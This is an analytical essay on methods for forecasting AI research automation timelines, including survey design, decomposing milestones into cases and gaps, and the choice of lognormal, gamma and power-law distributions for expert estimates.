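All the direct questions in these surveys concern the real world, where AI helps with research, companies buy more chips and the number of researchers grows. Respondents to the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The instructions do not rule out help from AI, though someone might take them to mean that people do all the research.

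Dividing the 24 years between the 2023 survey and 2047 by a progress multiplier would therefore be a mistake. Respondents may already have shortened their answers to allow for AI's help, and the division would then count that help twice. They probably differed in how much help they expected. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years, was broadly correct.

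The same problem affects the survey's closest equivalent to a takeoff question. Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than people at all professions within two years, and within thirty years, of first surpassing them at every task. The median answers were 10% and 60%. Those periods are calendar time in which AI does much of the work, so they are comparable with the final output of Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, not with its 19 or 95 years of human-only work.

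Hanson's method comes closer to a human-only time, since AI did little of the research in the two decades he asked about. But computers became much faster and the field grew during that period. If faster computers had produced half of a subfield's progress, the software work alone would have covered 2.5% of the distance in 20 years, not 5%. At that rate, the remaining 95% would take 760 years.

### A model question

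A better question would state the conditions and then ask for the time. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute used hypothetical conditions in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, who predicted how much progress would accelerate in each case. For the gap from SC to SAR, an interviewer might say:

> A leading AI company has just built an AI coder that does every coding task in AI research as well as the company's best programmer, but thirty times as fast. The company could run thirty copies for each of its researchers, but it bans the coder's use in research. Its 1,700 researchers and engineers have had a year to get used to working with nothing newer than the coding assistants of 2024. They may train and study new models, and they may have the AI coder write training examples. Apart from the 2024 assistants, no AI may choose experiments, write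 code for them, interpret the results or design training environments. The number of staff, their average skill and the supply of chips stay the same, and no training run may use more computation than the AI coder's did. The staff learn nothing from research done elsewhere. They finish when they have built an AI that can replace them. An AI passes this test if the company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. It must cover everything the staff now do to improve models, including preparing data and managing training runs. (1) What is the chance that the AI coder already passes this test? (2) What is the chance that the staff would never succeed, however long they worked? (3) Assuming neither is the case, what are the shortest and longest times you would find plausible? (4) What time are they equally likely to finish before or after?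 (5) If you learned that they finished before that time, what earlier time would they be equally likely to have finished before or after? If you learned that they finished after it, what later time would they be equally likely to have finished before or after? (6) What would they spend most of the time on?

The test of whether the AI can replace the staff is adapted from a definition of the SAR that Lifland and colleagues used in November 2026. The first question captures Kokotajlo and Lifland's chance of zero. The second lets people answer "never".

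The interviewer can then read the answers back in the fixed-years format. Suppose an expert gives a 15% chance of zero, a 5% chance of never and a median of four years for the remaining 80%. Half of that 80% falls within four years, so her answers imply a 55% chance that the staff finish by then. If her upper quartile for the same 80% is six and a half years, they imply a 75% chance by that time. If either figure surprises her, she can revise her answers.

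The expert's answer is a length of human-only, software-only work, which a forecaster can divide by a multiplier estimated under the same conditions. Experts who disagree are also more likely to have the same machine in mind, and the last question may show where they differ.

The conditions are still hard to imagine. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked people how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much of various inputs, such as researchers' effort or funding. More people than they expected answered 0% or 100%, and they suspect that some misunderstood the question. Those respondents had to imagine one change to a past they had mostly lived through, whereas an expert answering the model question has to imagine several changes to a future company.

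The test for finishing is also imperfect, because an AI could pass it without matching the best human researcher's taste. A company might prefer a million fast, fairly good AI researchers to a small team of brilliant people. An interviewer could require the AI to match the best researcher one on one, but experts would then need to agree on how to compare research taste. Some of the other conditions are arbitrary, such as not letting the staff read other companies' papers. Allowing this would shorten the time, perhaps by a lot.

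AI Impacts tested its survey by having people answer while explaining aloud what they thought each question meant. The same test would catch some misunderstandings of the model question. To measure the effect of the question's format, a forecaster could randomly give half the experts a version that asks for the chance of finishing within two, five and ten years. If the two groups' medians differed by a factor of two, as in the 2023 survey, the forecast would need to include the uncertainty from the format as well as the experts' own.

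## Splitting a milestone into cases and smaller gaps

An expert who can't say how long a whole step would take may still know something about its parts. The expert can list the different ways the research might go, estimate a time for each, and weight the times by probability. Or the expert can list what the researchers would have to achieve in sequence, estimate a time for each achievement, and add up the times. Kokotajlo and Lifland split the gap from SC to SAR into cases. The companion forecast of when an SC would arrive added up smaller gaps.

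### Four cases between SC and SAR

The cases differ in what the first SC would still lack as a researcher.

| What separates the SC from an SAR | Probability | Human-only time (median) | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 | none |
| New training environments | 25% | 2 years | 1 to 4 years |
| New training environments that need more computing power | 30% | about 5 years | 2 to 15 years |
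| A scientific obstacle | 30% | about 5 years | 2 to 15 years |

The 15% chance of no gap reflects how badly people predict which skills will be hard for machines. The best-known example is Moravec's paradox, that some things people do without effort are hard for machines while some that people find difficult are easy for them. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that skills learned from coding might carry over to research. Alternatively, great engineers and great scientists might differ mainly in what they know, and share general habits such as noticing when they are stuck.

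If the SC does lack something, it may need a new training environment, a set of practice tasks with a way to score the results. An SC might practice managing a team of other SCs, replicating a paper, or predicting an experiment's result before running it. A model whose training data stopped six months ago could try to predict the most promising breakthroughs since then.

The answers are hard to score because there is often no agreed measure of good research. But some coding tasks have the same problem, such as writing code that does what the scientist in charge intended. Whatever worked for those tasks might work for research "with a bit of extra tinkering". Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that human engineers would need one to four years to design, build and test the environments.

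The range is longer if the environments need more computing power than the SC's training did. The AI might have to practice on large research projects in which big teams of agents work for subjective years, instead of medium-sized coding projects that last months. Because of the cap on training runs, the researchers would first have to make training more efficient.

In the last case, better practice would not be enough. Research, unlike coding, may require learning from few examples, and that ability may depend more on a model's design and learning algorithm than on its training tasks. Or good research may be so much harder to recognize than good code that people need new training methods. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such an obstacle to take years, not decades, to overcome. They point out that AI game players went from AlphaGo to EfficientZero "in about a decade".

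AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, learned from an enormous number of games. EfficientZero, which appeared in 2021, learned to play Atari video games at a human level from about two hours of play. The interval between them was closer to six years than ten, which seems to favor a shorter estimate, but researchers' computing power also grew during those years. If that growth accounted for half of the progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume for AI in general, the software work alone would have taken about twelve years, near the top of their range. They also chose an obstacle that researchers had already overcome. A fairer sample would include obstacles from 2016 that remain.

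Kokotajlo and Lifland have another reason for optimism. They assume an SC arrives in March 2027, and they think most obstacles big enough to rule out an SAR that year would have ruled out the SC too.

The two longer cases have the same range, so separating them doesn't change the result. Together they put 60% of the probability on 2 to 15 years. The table also treats the cases as alternatives, although an SC could lack several things at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that researchers face a scientific obstacle if tinkering fails to solve the scoring problem, but don't explicitly add the time spent finding this out.

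### Combining the cases

Kokotajlo and Lifland replaced the three cases that take time with a single lognormal distribution, with a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. Readers can check this distribution against the table by multiplying each case's probability by the chance of finishing within a given time in that case. Adding the results gives the overall chance that the researchers finish within that time.

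A lognormal with an interval of 1 to 4 years gives a 90% chance of finishing within four years, and one with an interval of 2 to 15 years gives about 34%. Weighted by the probabilities of their cases, these add up to 25% × 0.90 + 60% × 0.34, or about 43%. The three cases have a combined probability of 85%, so the chance of finishing within four years if the SC is not already an SAR is 43/85, or about 51%. The median is therefore just under four years, as published.

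The same calculation for ten years gives about 84%, while the published interval implies 90%. The medians agree, but the single lognormal has a thinner right tail.

| Distribution, if the SC is not already an SAR | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published lognormal | 1.5 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| Mixture of the three cases | 1.4 years | 3.9 years | 12.7 years |

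Kokotajlo and Lifland describe their published lognormal distribution as an approximation. It closely matches the median of the mixture of their cases, but it gives about a 3% chance that the work takes more than 15 years, compared with about 7% in the mixture.

Later in the same document, when they begin to estimate the gap from SAR to SIAR, they give the 90th percentile for SC to SAR as 20 years rather than the earlier 10. They don't explain the difference, and the 20-year figure may be left over from an earlier draft. Their table of cases implies a third value, about 13 years.

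### Seven gaps between a benchmark and an SC

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when an SC will arrive, starting from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The tasks resemble the work of engineers at AI companies, such as writing a script to train a model or making code run faster. The forecast uses five of the seven tasks and calls the benchmark "saturated" when an AI averages a score of 1.5, which Lifland and Jurkovic think is about what the best human would score with eight hours for each task.

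An AI could reach this score and still be far from an SC, because the tasks are short, self-contained and automatically scored. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore defined a series of milestones, each adding a requirement to the earlier ones. An AI can't reach a later milestone before an earlier one, so the times between them can be added together.

The table gives each forecaster's median, with the 80% interval in brackets. The unit is a month of progress at the 2024 pace, which includes growth in computing power. The FutureSearch column combines the estimates of two professional forecasters.

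| Gap | What the AI must newly be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Coding projects that take people about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Work on code files totaling up to 500,000 lines or more | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
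| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Do all this 30 times as fast, with 30 agents for each human engineer | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other gaps | Whatever else an SC needs | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

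The medians for the individual gaps add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The median of the total time is usually higher than these sums because the estimates are skewed toward long times. Feedback loops and the unnamed "other gaps" account for 27 of the 42 months between FutureSearch's sum and Jurkovic's, which a single overall estimate from each forecaster would not have shown.

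The forecasters came closest to agreeing on the time horizon gap, which they calculated from a measured trend. Lifland thought that an AI that saturated RE-Bench could do tasks of about two and a half hours with 80% reliability, and that the next milestone required about 90 hours. That is a little over five doublings, or about 15 months at three months per doubling. Lifland's simulation, which also allowed the doublings to speed up or slow down, gave a median of 18 months.

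### From a guess to a range

The other gaps depend more on intuition. Lifland's estimate for feedback loops, 0.8 to 45 months, is the product of three guesses.

On RE-Bench, an AI can make many attempts and keep the one with the best score. Lifland guessed that losing this advantage would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He thought this accounted for only 5% to 50% of the gap between RE-Bench and tasks that are very hard to evaluate, so he scaled the delay up to estimate the whole gap. He then guessed that an AI able to do massive coding projects would already have closed 50% to 90% of the gap, leaving 10% to 50%. He asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine the ranges, and accepted its answer because it seemed "roughly right".

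The answer can be reproduced by treating each guess as the 80% interval of a lognormal distribution and assuming that the three are independent. The median of each is the square root of the product of its ends:

- delay without repeated attempts: √(1 × 18) = 4.24 months
- multiplier for the full difference: √(2 × 20) = 6.32
- share still to cover: √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224

Multiplying the three gives 6.0 months, which is Lifland's published median. Combining their spreads gives a range of 0.8 to 45 months. That range assumes a multiplier of 2 to 20, as 5% to 50% implies. Lifland's notes list the multiplier as 2 to 10, but that would give a range of about 0.7 to 27 months, so the 10 is probably a mistake.

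The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has measured how much of the gap to hard-to-evaluate tasks an AI has closed once it no longer needs repeated attempts. Lifland also had conflicting intuitions. He felt that an AI that could do long projects with clear feedback would easily learn to do vaguer ones. But progress on easily scored tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while its effect on real work had been smaller than he expected.

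Jurkovic's reasoning about the same gap led to a longer time than the published estimate. Jurkovic put the value of repeated attempts at four to eight months of progress and guessed that this was a third of the gap, which made the whole gap 12 to 24 months. Other progress would already have covered about half of that, leaving 6 to 12 months. As a check, Jurkovic used METR's data on "messier" tasks, which are more like real work. AI performance on these lagged its performance on tidier tasks by about seven months for tasks longer than an hour and by 15 months for shorter ones. Jurkovic's median was still three months, partly because training on easily scored tasks might generalize well to others.

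FutureSearch's forecasters were more pessimistic. They noted that AI agents had checked their RE-Bench scores at least 25 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. An AI that relies so heavily on the score may do badly without it, though they expected this difference to mostly disappear by the time AI reached the earlier milestones. They also thought the AI would need to remember and balance the changing preferences of dozens of people in an organization.

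Writing out the steps makes mistakes easier to find. In December 2025, Lifland added a correction to his estimate for cost and speed. He had reasoned about how quickly AI would become faster and cheaper, but should have reasoned about speed and the number of copies. The corrected method gives 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data, instead of 6.9 months.

### Allowing for unknown obstacles

The last gap in the table is an allowance for difficulties that nobody thought to list. Project planners call this a contingency, and can base it on how far similar projects have overrun. Lifland and Jurkovic had no such record for AI milestones. They say only that the number accounts for "unknown unknowns". FutureSearch's explanation repeats the one it gave for feedback loops. The allowance is 13% of the total of Lifland's medians, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's.

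People tend to make such allowances too small. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments in which people saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, and estimated how often each was the cause. Some people saw a version with several major causes missing. They should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" to cover the missing causes, but they raised it far too little. Car mechanics made the same mistake. A forecaster looking at six named gaps may likewise think the list is more complete than it is.

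The table of cases for SC to SAR has no row for unknown obstacles. The "scientific obstacle" case is broad enough to include many of them, but its range comes from obstacles that Kokotajlo and Lifland could imagine.

### Guesses in series

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman credits the forecasters with trying to estimate important quantities in more than one way. When two methods agree, an error in one matters less. But he found that they often had only one method, so he argues that the result deserves less trust than any single step.

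How much less depends on how the guesses combine. Newman's point is strongest for Lifland's estimate for feedback loops, which multiplies them. The tops of the three ranges being multiplied are 18, 10 and 5 times their bottoms, and the top of the final range is 56 times its bottom.

When a forecaster adds up the times for several gaps, an overestimate of one can offset an underestimate of another, so the total can be less uncertain in percentage terms than its parts. But the errors offset each other less if the same mistake affects every gap. Lifland and Jurkovic allow for that by assuming a correlation of 0.7 between the gaps, so a simulation with one long gap tends to have other long gaps.

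Cases are even less fragile, because a mistake about one affects the result only in proportion to its probability. If a scientific obstacle would really take 4 to 30 years, twice as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed, the median for the three cases would rise from 3.9 years to about 5. The bigger danger is a mistake that all the cases share, such as expecting research to go too smoothly.

Newman raised that possibility too. He cited Hofstadter's law, a joke that things always take longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. He thought that breaking a very complex project into a few simple milestones made this mistake more likely. In the comments, an *AI 2027* writer agreed with the essay's criticism of the chain of guesses and accepted that if the forecasts resemble planning, they probably share its biases. Greenblatt agreed that the law could apply to human-only times,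 but pointed out that the published times were already long.

### The displayed curve and the date in the simulation

A physicist who writes under the name titotal objected to the first step in the chain, estimating when AI would saturate RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic show an S-shaped curve, fitted to past scores, that reaches 1.5 in 2026. The simulation instead uses date ranges that the forecasters chose: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and FutureSearch, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. In titotal's view, the write-up implied that the simulation used the curve's date directly.

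The AI Futures Project answered in December 2025 with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The response concedes that the original explanation was not fully clear, but denies that the explanation misrepresented the model. The original write-up had listed the forecasters' ranges and explained that they departed from the curve because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. Their ranges also differed, which would have been impossible if each forecaster had simply used the curve.

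This answers the charge of concealment, but the stated reason only partly explains the numbers. The lack of a new record is a reason to expect saturation later than the curve predicts. However, a lognormal with Jurkovic's range, measured from April 2025, has its median around the end of 2025, earlier than the curve's date.

The curve also depends on a judgement about where scores level off. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of around 2.0, and reported that changing it by 0.25 moved the saturation date by about half a year. A ceiling below 1.5 would mean that AI never saturates the benchmark. The *Response* defends choosing a ceiling by judgement, since the forecasters based theirs on METR's estimates of the highest achievable scores, but it accepts problems with how the model joined the RE-Bench step to the time horizon step. The saturation date is therefore best treated as an expert's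 opinion informed by data, like the gaps that follow it.

### Does splitting a question improve the answer?

The *Response* argues that the alternative to a model is intuition alone, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Research on judgement supports this only under certain conditions.

In 1994, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reported experiments in which 280 people estimated quantities either directly or by estimating the parts and multiplying them. Splitting helped when the quantity was extremely large and people were very unsure of it. For other quantities, it often made the estimates worse. Splitting helps most when people know more about the parts than about the whole. Someone who can't guess how many diapers a country uses in a year may have a fair idea of how many babies it has and how many diapers each needs.

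The time horizon gap has this advantage because METR had measured how fast the horizon was growing, but the feedback loops gap probably does not. A researcher who has no idea how long the feedback loops gap would take is unlikely to know what share of it repeated attempts make up.

Studies of project planning are closer to the question of human-only times. In a 2004 paper, the software engineering researcher Magne Jørgensen compared how seven teams of software professionals estimated the effort projects would need. He found that estimating a project as a whole seemed to work well only when the team could recall a very similar one. Otherwise, he recommended estimating the parts separately and adding them up. Nobody has turned an SC into an SAR before, which favors splitting the question.

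Splitting also tends to lengthen estimates. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found in 2004 that people who listed the steps of a task, such as formatting a document, gave longer estimates and underestimated the time less than people who did not. This is encouraging for the gap method, but the tasks were short and familiar, and people could list their steps.

Lifland's forecasts changed in the same direction. His median date for an SC was August 2027 when he simply extended the trend in time horizons, and December 2028 when he estimated the gaps separately. He gave the second method more weight, but his overall median was 2030, mainly because he expected the factors missing from both models to delay an SC more than they would hasten it. He had already included five and a half months for unknown obstacles.

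## Turning a stated range into a lognormal distribution

Simulating a forecast requires a probability for every possible time, but a stated range of 1.5 to 10 years gives only two points. Kokotajlo and Lifland filled in the rest by assuming that the time from SC to SAR, if it isn't zero, follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution, or bell curve.

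### Why forecasters use it

A lognormal distribution suits these estimates because it allows only positive times. A normal distribution fitted directly to years, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years, would include a 4% chance of a negative time.

A lognormal distribution also suits quantities that come from multiplying. The time for a research program might be the number of problems, times the number of attempts per problem, times the length of an attempt. Suppose an expert's best guess is four years, but each of these factors could be half or twice what she thinks. If all three are half as large, the work takes six months, and if all three are doubled, it takes 32 years. Both results differ from four years by a factor of eight, but the first is three and a half years below it and the second is 28 years above.

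The product of many independent positive factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. JMP, a maker of statistical software, explains the lognormal this way. The argument is only suggestive for research, because there are just three factors and they probably aren't independent. A harder problem is likely to need both more attempts and longer ones.

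The times of successive stages add instead of multiplying, which can produce a thinner tail. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a theoretical paper on the timing of an intelligence explosion, includes a model in which the total time is a sum of random waits, each on average a fixed fraction of the one before. The chance of a very long total then falls exponentially with its length. But the model treats the average waits as known, while an expert estimating a human-only time is mostly unsure about those averages, and that uncertainty can make the tail long again.

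According to NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a US government handbook for engineers, people sometimes choose a distribution because of the physics of how parts fail and sometimes only because it has fitted data well. There are no past cases of SC to SAR, so nobody can choose a distribution for it by its fit to data.

### The recipe

For an 80% interval from *a* to *b*:

- median = √(*a* × *b*)
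- σ = ln(*b*/*a*) / 2.563
- mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

The number σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the times and measures how spread out the times are in ratio terms. The 2.563 appears because the 10th and 90th percentiles of any bell curve are 2.563 standard deviations apart.

For 1.5 to 10 years:

- median = √(1.5 × 10) = 3.9 years
- σ = ln(6.67) / 2.563 = 0.74
- mean = 3.9 × e^0.274 = 5.1 years

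Kokotajlo and Lifland round the median up to four. The mean is more than a year longer than the median because a few very long times raise it.

To simulate one possible outcome, a computer draws a number *z* from a standard bell curve and calculates 3.87 × e^(0.74*z*). This gives 8.1 years when *z* is 1 and 1.8 years when *z* is −1. About two thirds of draws fall between −1 and 1, so the true time has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2.1 of the median.

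The same method works for quartiles if the forecaster divides by 1.349 instead of 2.563. If an expert's quartiles are 2.5 and 6.5 years, the median is 4.0 years and the 80% interval is 1.6 to 10 years.

A wide range can have consequences that the expert never considered. Lifland and Jurkovic both gave 0.5 to 18 months for the engineering complexity gap. The lognormal for that range has a median of three months and a mean of eight, with a 5% chance that the gap takes nine days or less. A lognormal is symmetric in ratios, so stretching the upper end without moving the median also adds probability to very short times.

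### Why the median isn't a free choice

A lognormal has two parameters, and the two ends of the interval determine both. On a logarithmic scale, the median lies halfway between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Halfway between ln 1.5 and ln 10 is ln 3.87, so if an expert says "1.5 to 10 years" and the forecaster fits a lognormal, the median will be about 3.9 years, whether or not the expert believes it.

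Lifland and Jurkovic state this rule for every gap in their forecast except the time horizon gap, and their own medians follow it. Several of FutureSearch's medians don't, perhaps because they combine two people's answers. For feedback loops, FutureSearch's median is 18.3 months, but its interval of 1.7 to 58 months implies a median of 9.9. Over the six gaps that the rule covers, FutureSearch's stated medians add up to 62 months and the medians implied by its intervals add up to 46, so a simulation that used only the ends of the intervals would leave out about a quarter of the time.

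The later gaps in the takeoff forecast don't fit a lognormal distribution either. If the interval for SAR to SIAR, 2.3 to 380 years, were lognormal, its median would be 30 years, but Kokotajlo and Lifland give 19. They call only the estimates for SC to SAR lognormal.

Suppose an expert gives 1.5, 6 and 10 years as her 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. A lognormal fitted to the 10th and 90th percentiles has a median of 3.9 years instead of 6. Fitting it to the 50th and 90th keeps the median at 6 but raises the 10th percentile from 1.5 to 3.6 years. The forecaster can ask the expert which two numbers she is surest of, or use a more flexible curve.

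If she says 1.5, 3 and 10 years, adding a fixed minimum of 1.1 years makes the lognormal match all three numbers. NIST describes the same kind of minimum in the Weibull distribution as a waiting time before which no failure can occur. For an AI milestone, the minimum could represent the time the final training run takes.

### If the milestone does not arrive

Suppose the researchers have worked for four years and still have no SAR. An expert whose forecast was the 1.5-to-10-year lognormal should now rule out times under four years and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they total 100%. She originally gave a 48% chance that the work would take more than four years and a 24% chance that it would take more than 6.5 years. Since 24% is half of 48%, her new median is 6.5 years, which leaves a median remaining wait of 2.5 years.

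| Years without success | Chance, at the start, of waiting this long | Chance of success in the next year | Median remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3% | 3.9 years |
| 2 | 81% | 22% | 2.6 years |
| 4 | 48% | 24% | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 10% | 21% | 3.1 years |
| 20 | 1.3% | 16% | 4.2 years |

The remaining wait shrinks at first and then grows, returning to its original 3.9 years after about 17 years without success.

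The cause is the chance of success per year, which statisticians call the hazard rate. In every lognormal, this rate starts at zero, rises to a maximum and then falls very slowly towards zero. In this example the maximum comes after about four and a half years. Sweet (1990), in *On the hazard rate of the lognormal distribution*, argued that some published plots of the rate were wrong or misleading. Minitab's *Uses of the lognormal distribution to model reliability data* describes the same pattern for machines, with diesel generator fans as one example.

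The pattern makes some sense for research. Success in the first few months is unlikely because the researchers have barely started. Over the next few years, they reach the period when the expert thought they would most likely finish. If they are still working after ten years, the problem is probably one of the hard ones, so they are less likely to solve it in the next year than they were in the fifth.

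If an expert says "four more years" at the start and again four years later, her estimates don't fit this distribution unless she has learned something else in the meantime. She usually will have, because the calculation uses only the fact that the SAR hasn't arrived, whereas a real research team would also know how many of its problems it had solved.

An interviewer can check whether a lognormal fits an expert's beliefs by asking, "If ten years passed without success, how much longer would you expect it to take?" The lognormal fits if the expert answers "about three years", but an answer of "another ten" means the distribution needs a heavier tail.

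### What makes a tail heavy

*The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, defines a heavy tail by comparison with the exponential distribution. A wait that follows an exponential distribution has the same chance of ending in the next year however long it has already lasted. NIST notes that the exponential is the only distribution with a constant rate. The chance that the wait lasts longer than *t* years is e^(−μ*t*), where μ is the rate.

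A distribution has a heavy tail if, for every positive μ, its chance of exceeding *t* divided by e^(−μ*t*) is unbounded as *t* grows. Its tail must eventually fall more slowly than any exponential curve, even one that falls very slowly because μ is tiny.

The lognormal meets this definition, and so does the power law, whose tail is heavier still:

- exponential: the chance of exceeding *t* is e^(−μ*t*)
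- lognormal: it falls roughly like e^(−(ln(*t*/*m*))² / 2σ²), where *m* is the median
- power law: it is (*t*/*t*₀)^(−*k*), where *t*₀ is the shortest possible time and *k* sets how fast the tail falls

In a power law, each doubling of the time divides the remaining probability by the same factor. In the lognormal for SC to SAR, that factor grows, from 7.5 between 10 and 20 years to about 17 between 20 and 40. In an exponential, the factor is squared with each doubling.

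A heavy tail in this technical sense can still be small in practice. An exponential with the same median of 3.9 years gives a 2.8% probability of waiting more than 20 years, twice the lognormal's. The lognormal gives the higher probability only for waits beyond about 39 years, where both probabilities are below one in a thousand.

The distribution's shape matters more when the forecaster specifies only the range. All three distributions in this table have an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. The gamma distribution is skewed like the lognormal, but its tail eventually falls about as fast as an exponential's.

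| Shape | Median | Chance of more than 20 years | Chance of more than 40 years | Median remaining wait after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 4.5 years | 0.3% | 0.0002% | 2.1 years |
| Lognormal | 3.9 years | 1.3% | 0.08% | 3.1 years |
| Power law | 2.5 years | 4.5% | 2% | 8.2 years |

All three distributions in the table fit the expert's two numbers equally well. Their medians differ by less than a factor of two, but their chances of a 40-year wait differ by a factor of about 10,000. A power law also has no typical scale, so the remaining wait is always the same fraction of the time already elapsed, here 82%. As Nair and colleagues point out, data that fit a heavy-tailed distribution can imply an infinite average, but a lognormal's average is always finite.

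### Gamma curves and other alternatives

AI Impacts and its collaborators fitted a gamma curve to the three points that each AI researcher gave in their surveys. Adamczewski objects that a gamma curve, like a lognormal, has only two parameters and so can't generally pass through three points. He adds that the earlier analyses never justified choosing it.

Some of the fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance that an event would happen within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%. The fitting method minimized the squared differences between probabilities, so a gap of five percentage points counted the same near 50% as near 99%. In the worst cases, the curve matched two of the three answers exactly and missed the 10% or 90% point. Adamczewski recommends either minimizing log loss, which penalizes errors near 0% and 100%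 much more heavily, or using curves flexible enough to pass through all three points.

These changes barely affected the combined forecast, because most of the individual fits were acceptable. But when a forecast comes from only one or two people, a single curve that misstates the 90th percentile makes the forecast's 90th percentile wrong too.

Alternatives to the lognormal include the Weibull and triangular distributions. NIST explains that the Weibull distribution can describe the time until the first of many competing processes causes a failure. By analogy, it might suit a milestone that many teams pursue in different ways, where only the first success counts. A triangular distribution rises in a straight line to a peak, then falls in a straight line to zero. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses triangular distributions for its inputs,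 such as how quickly research gets harder. For a duration, this shape would rule out any time beyond a chosen maximum, and few experts could defend such a limit.

None of these smooth curves can give exactly zero a positive probability. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation can include their 15% chance of zero by returning zero in 15% of runs and drawing from the lognormal in the rest. That 15% no longer applies once the company tests its SC and finds that it isn't an SAR.

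A lump at "never" behaves in the opposite way, growing as time passes without success. Suppose an expert gives a 15% chance of zero, a 5% chance of never and an 80% chance of a time from the lognormal. The 5% chance of never hardly affects the original median, but it grows to 11% after four years without success, 38% after ten and 82% after twenty. After ten years, the median remaining wait is about eight years, instead of the three it would be without the lump. After twenty, there is no median because the chance of never is more than half.

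Surveys suggest that such lumps are common. In Adamczewski's data, at least 15% of the respondents who were asked for probabilities at fixed dates gave a 0% chance that machines could do every occupation within 50 years. Some may have meant "never" and others "much later". If someone answers 0% for all three dates, any curve that starts late enough will fit, so the analyst's method determines the forecast.

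### How long mathematical proofs take

The best test of a distribution's shape is a large set of real durations. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) provides one of the few such sets for hard intellectual problems. It followed up a *New Scientist* article that used 18 solved problems to estimate when someone would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. The article's sample left out the problems that take longest because it included only solved ones.

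Hisano and Sornette took Wikipedia's list of conjectures and found dates for 144 of them, of which mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. An exponential distribution with a 1% chance of a solution per year, or an average wait of 100 years, fitted about as well as anything else. They also tried a lognormal with a median of 67 years and σ of 1.2, which gives an 80% interval of 14 to 310 years. They had too little data to tell the two distributions apart.

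The choice between an exponential and a lognormal distribution has little effect on near-term forecasts but a large effect on distant ones. For a conjecture that has been open for 41 years, the exponential gives an 11% chance of a solution in the next 12 years and the lognormal gives 12%. For one open for 300 years, the median remaining wait is 69 years under the exponential and 166 years under the lognormal.

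The true distribution could also have a heavy tail that Hisano and Sornette's data don't show. The number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population, so most conjectures are too young to have taken centuries. Even if the true tail were heavy, the distribution of observed times would fall off at least as fast as an exponential with a rate of 2% a year. Short times are also underrepresented, because a conjecture proved within a few years seldom becomes famous enough for the list. Hisano and Sornette dropped times under 20 years from part of their analysis to reduce this problem.

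They estimated a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024, but it was still open at the end of that year. They say they allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but a constant 1% chance a year over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, also gives 41%. If they calculated it that way, they failed to account for the problem still being open in 2012, which left only an 11% chance over the remaining 12 years at the same rate.

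Conjectures resemble the "scientific obstacle" case for SC to SAR, since nobody knows in advance what idea will work. But most of them had no full-time team, and the number of mathematicians grew, whereas a human-only time is defined for a fixed staff doing little else. A century-long average for famous conjectures therefore isn't evidence that an SAR would take a century. The spread may be more useful than the average. In the fitted lognormal, the slow end of the 80% interval is about 22 times the fast end, compared with less than seven for SC to SAR. Part of that spread comes from mixing easy and hard conjectures, but an expert who can't tell how hard a problem is faces the same mixture.

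### How long software work takes

*A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (2019) examines tasks at SiP, a software company. Staff finished 51% of the tasks on the day they started them, but some tasks that needed little effort stayed open for many working days. Power laws described both the delay before a task began and the time from start to finish.

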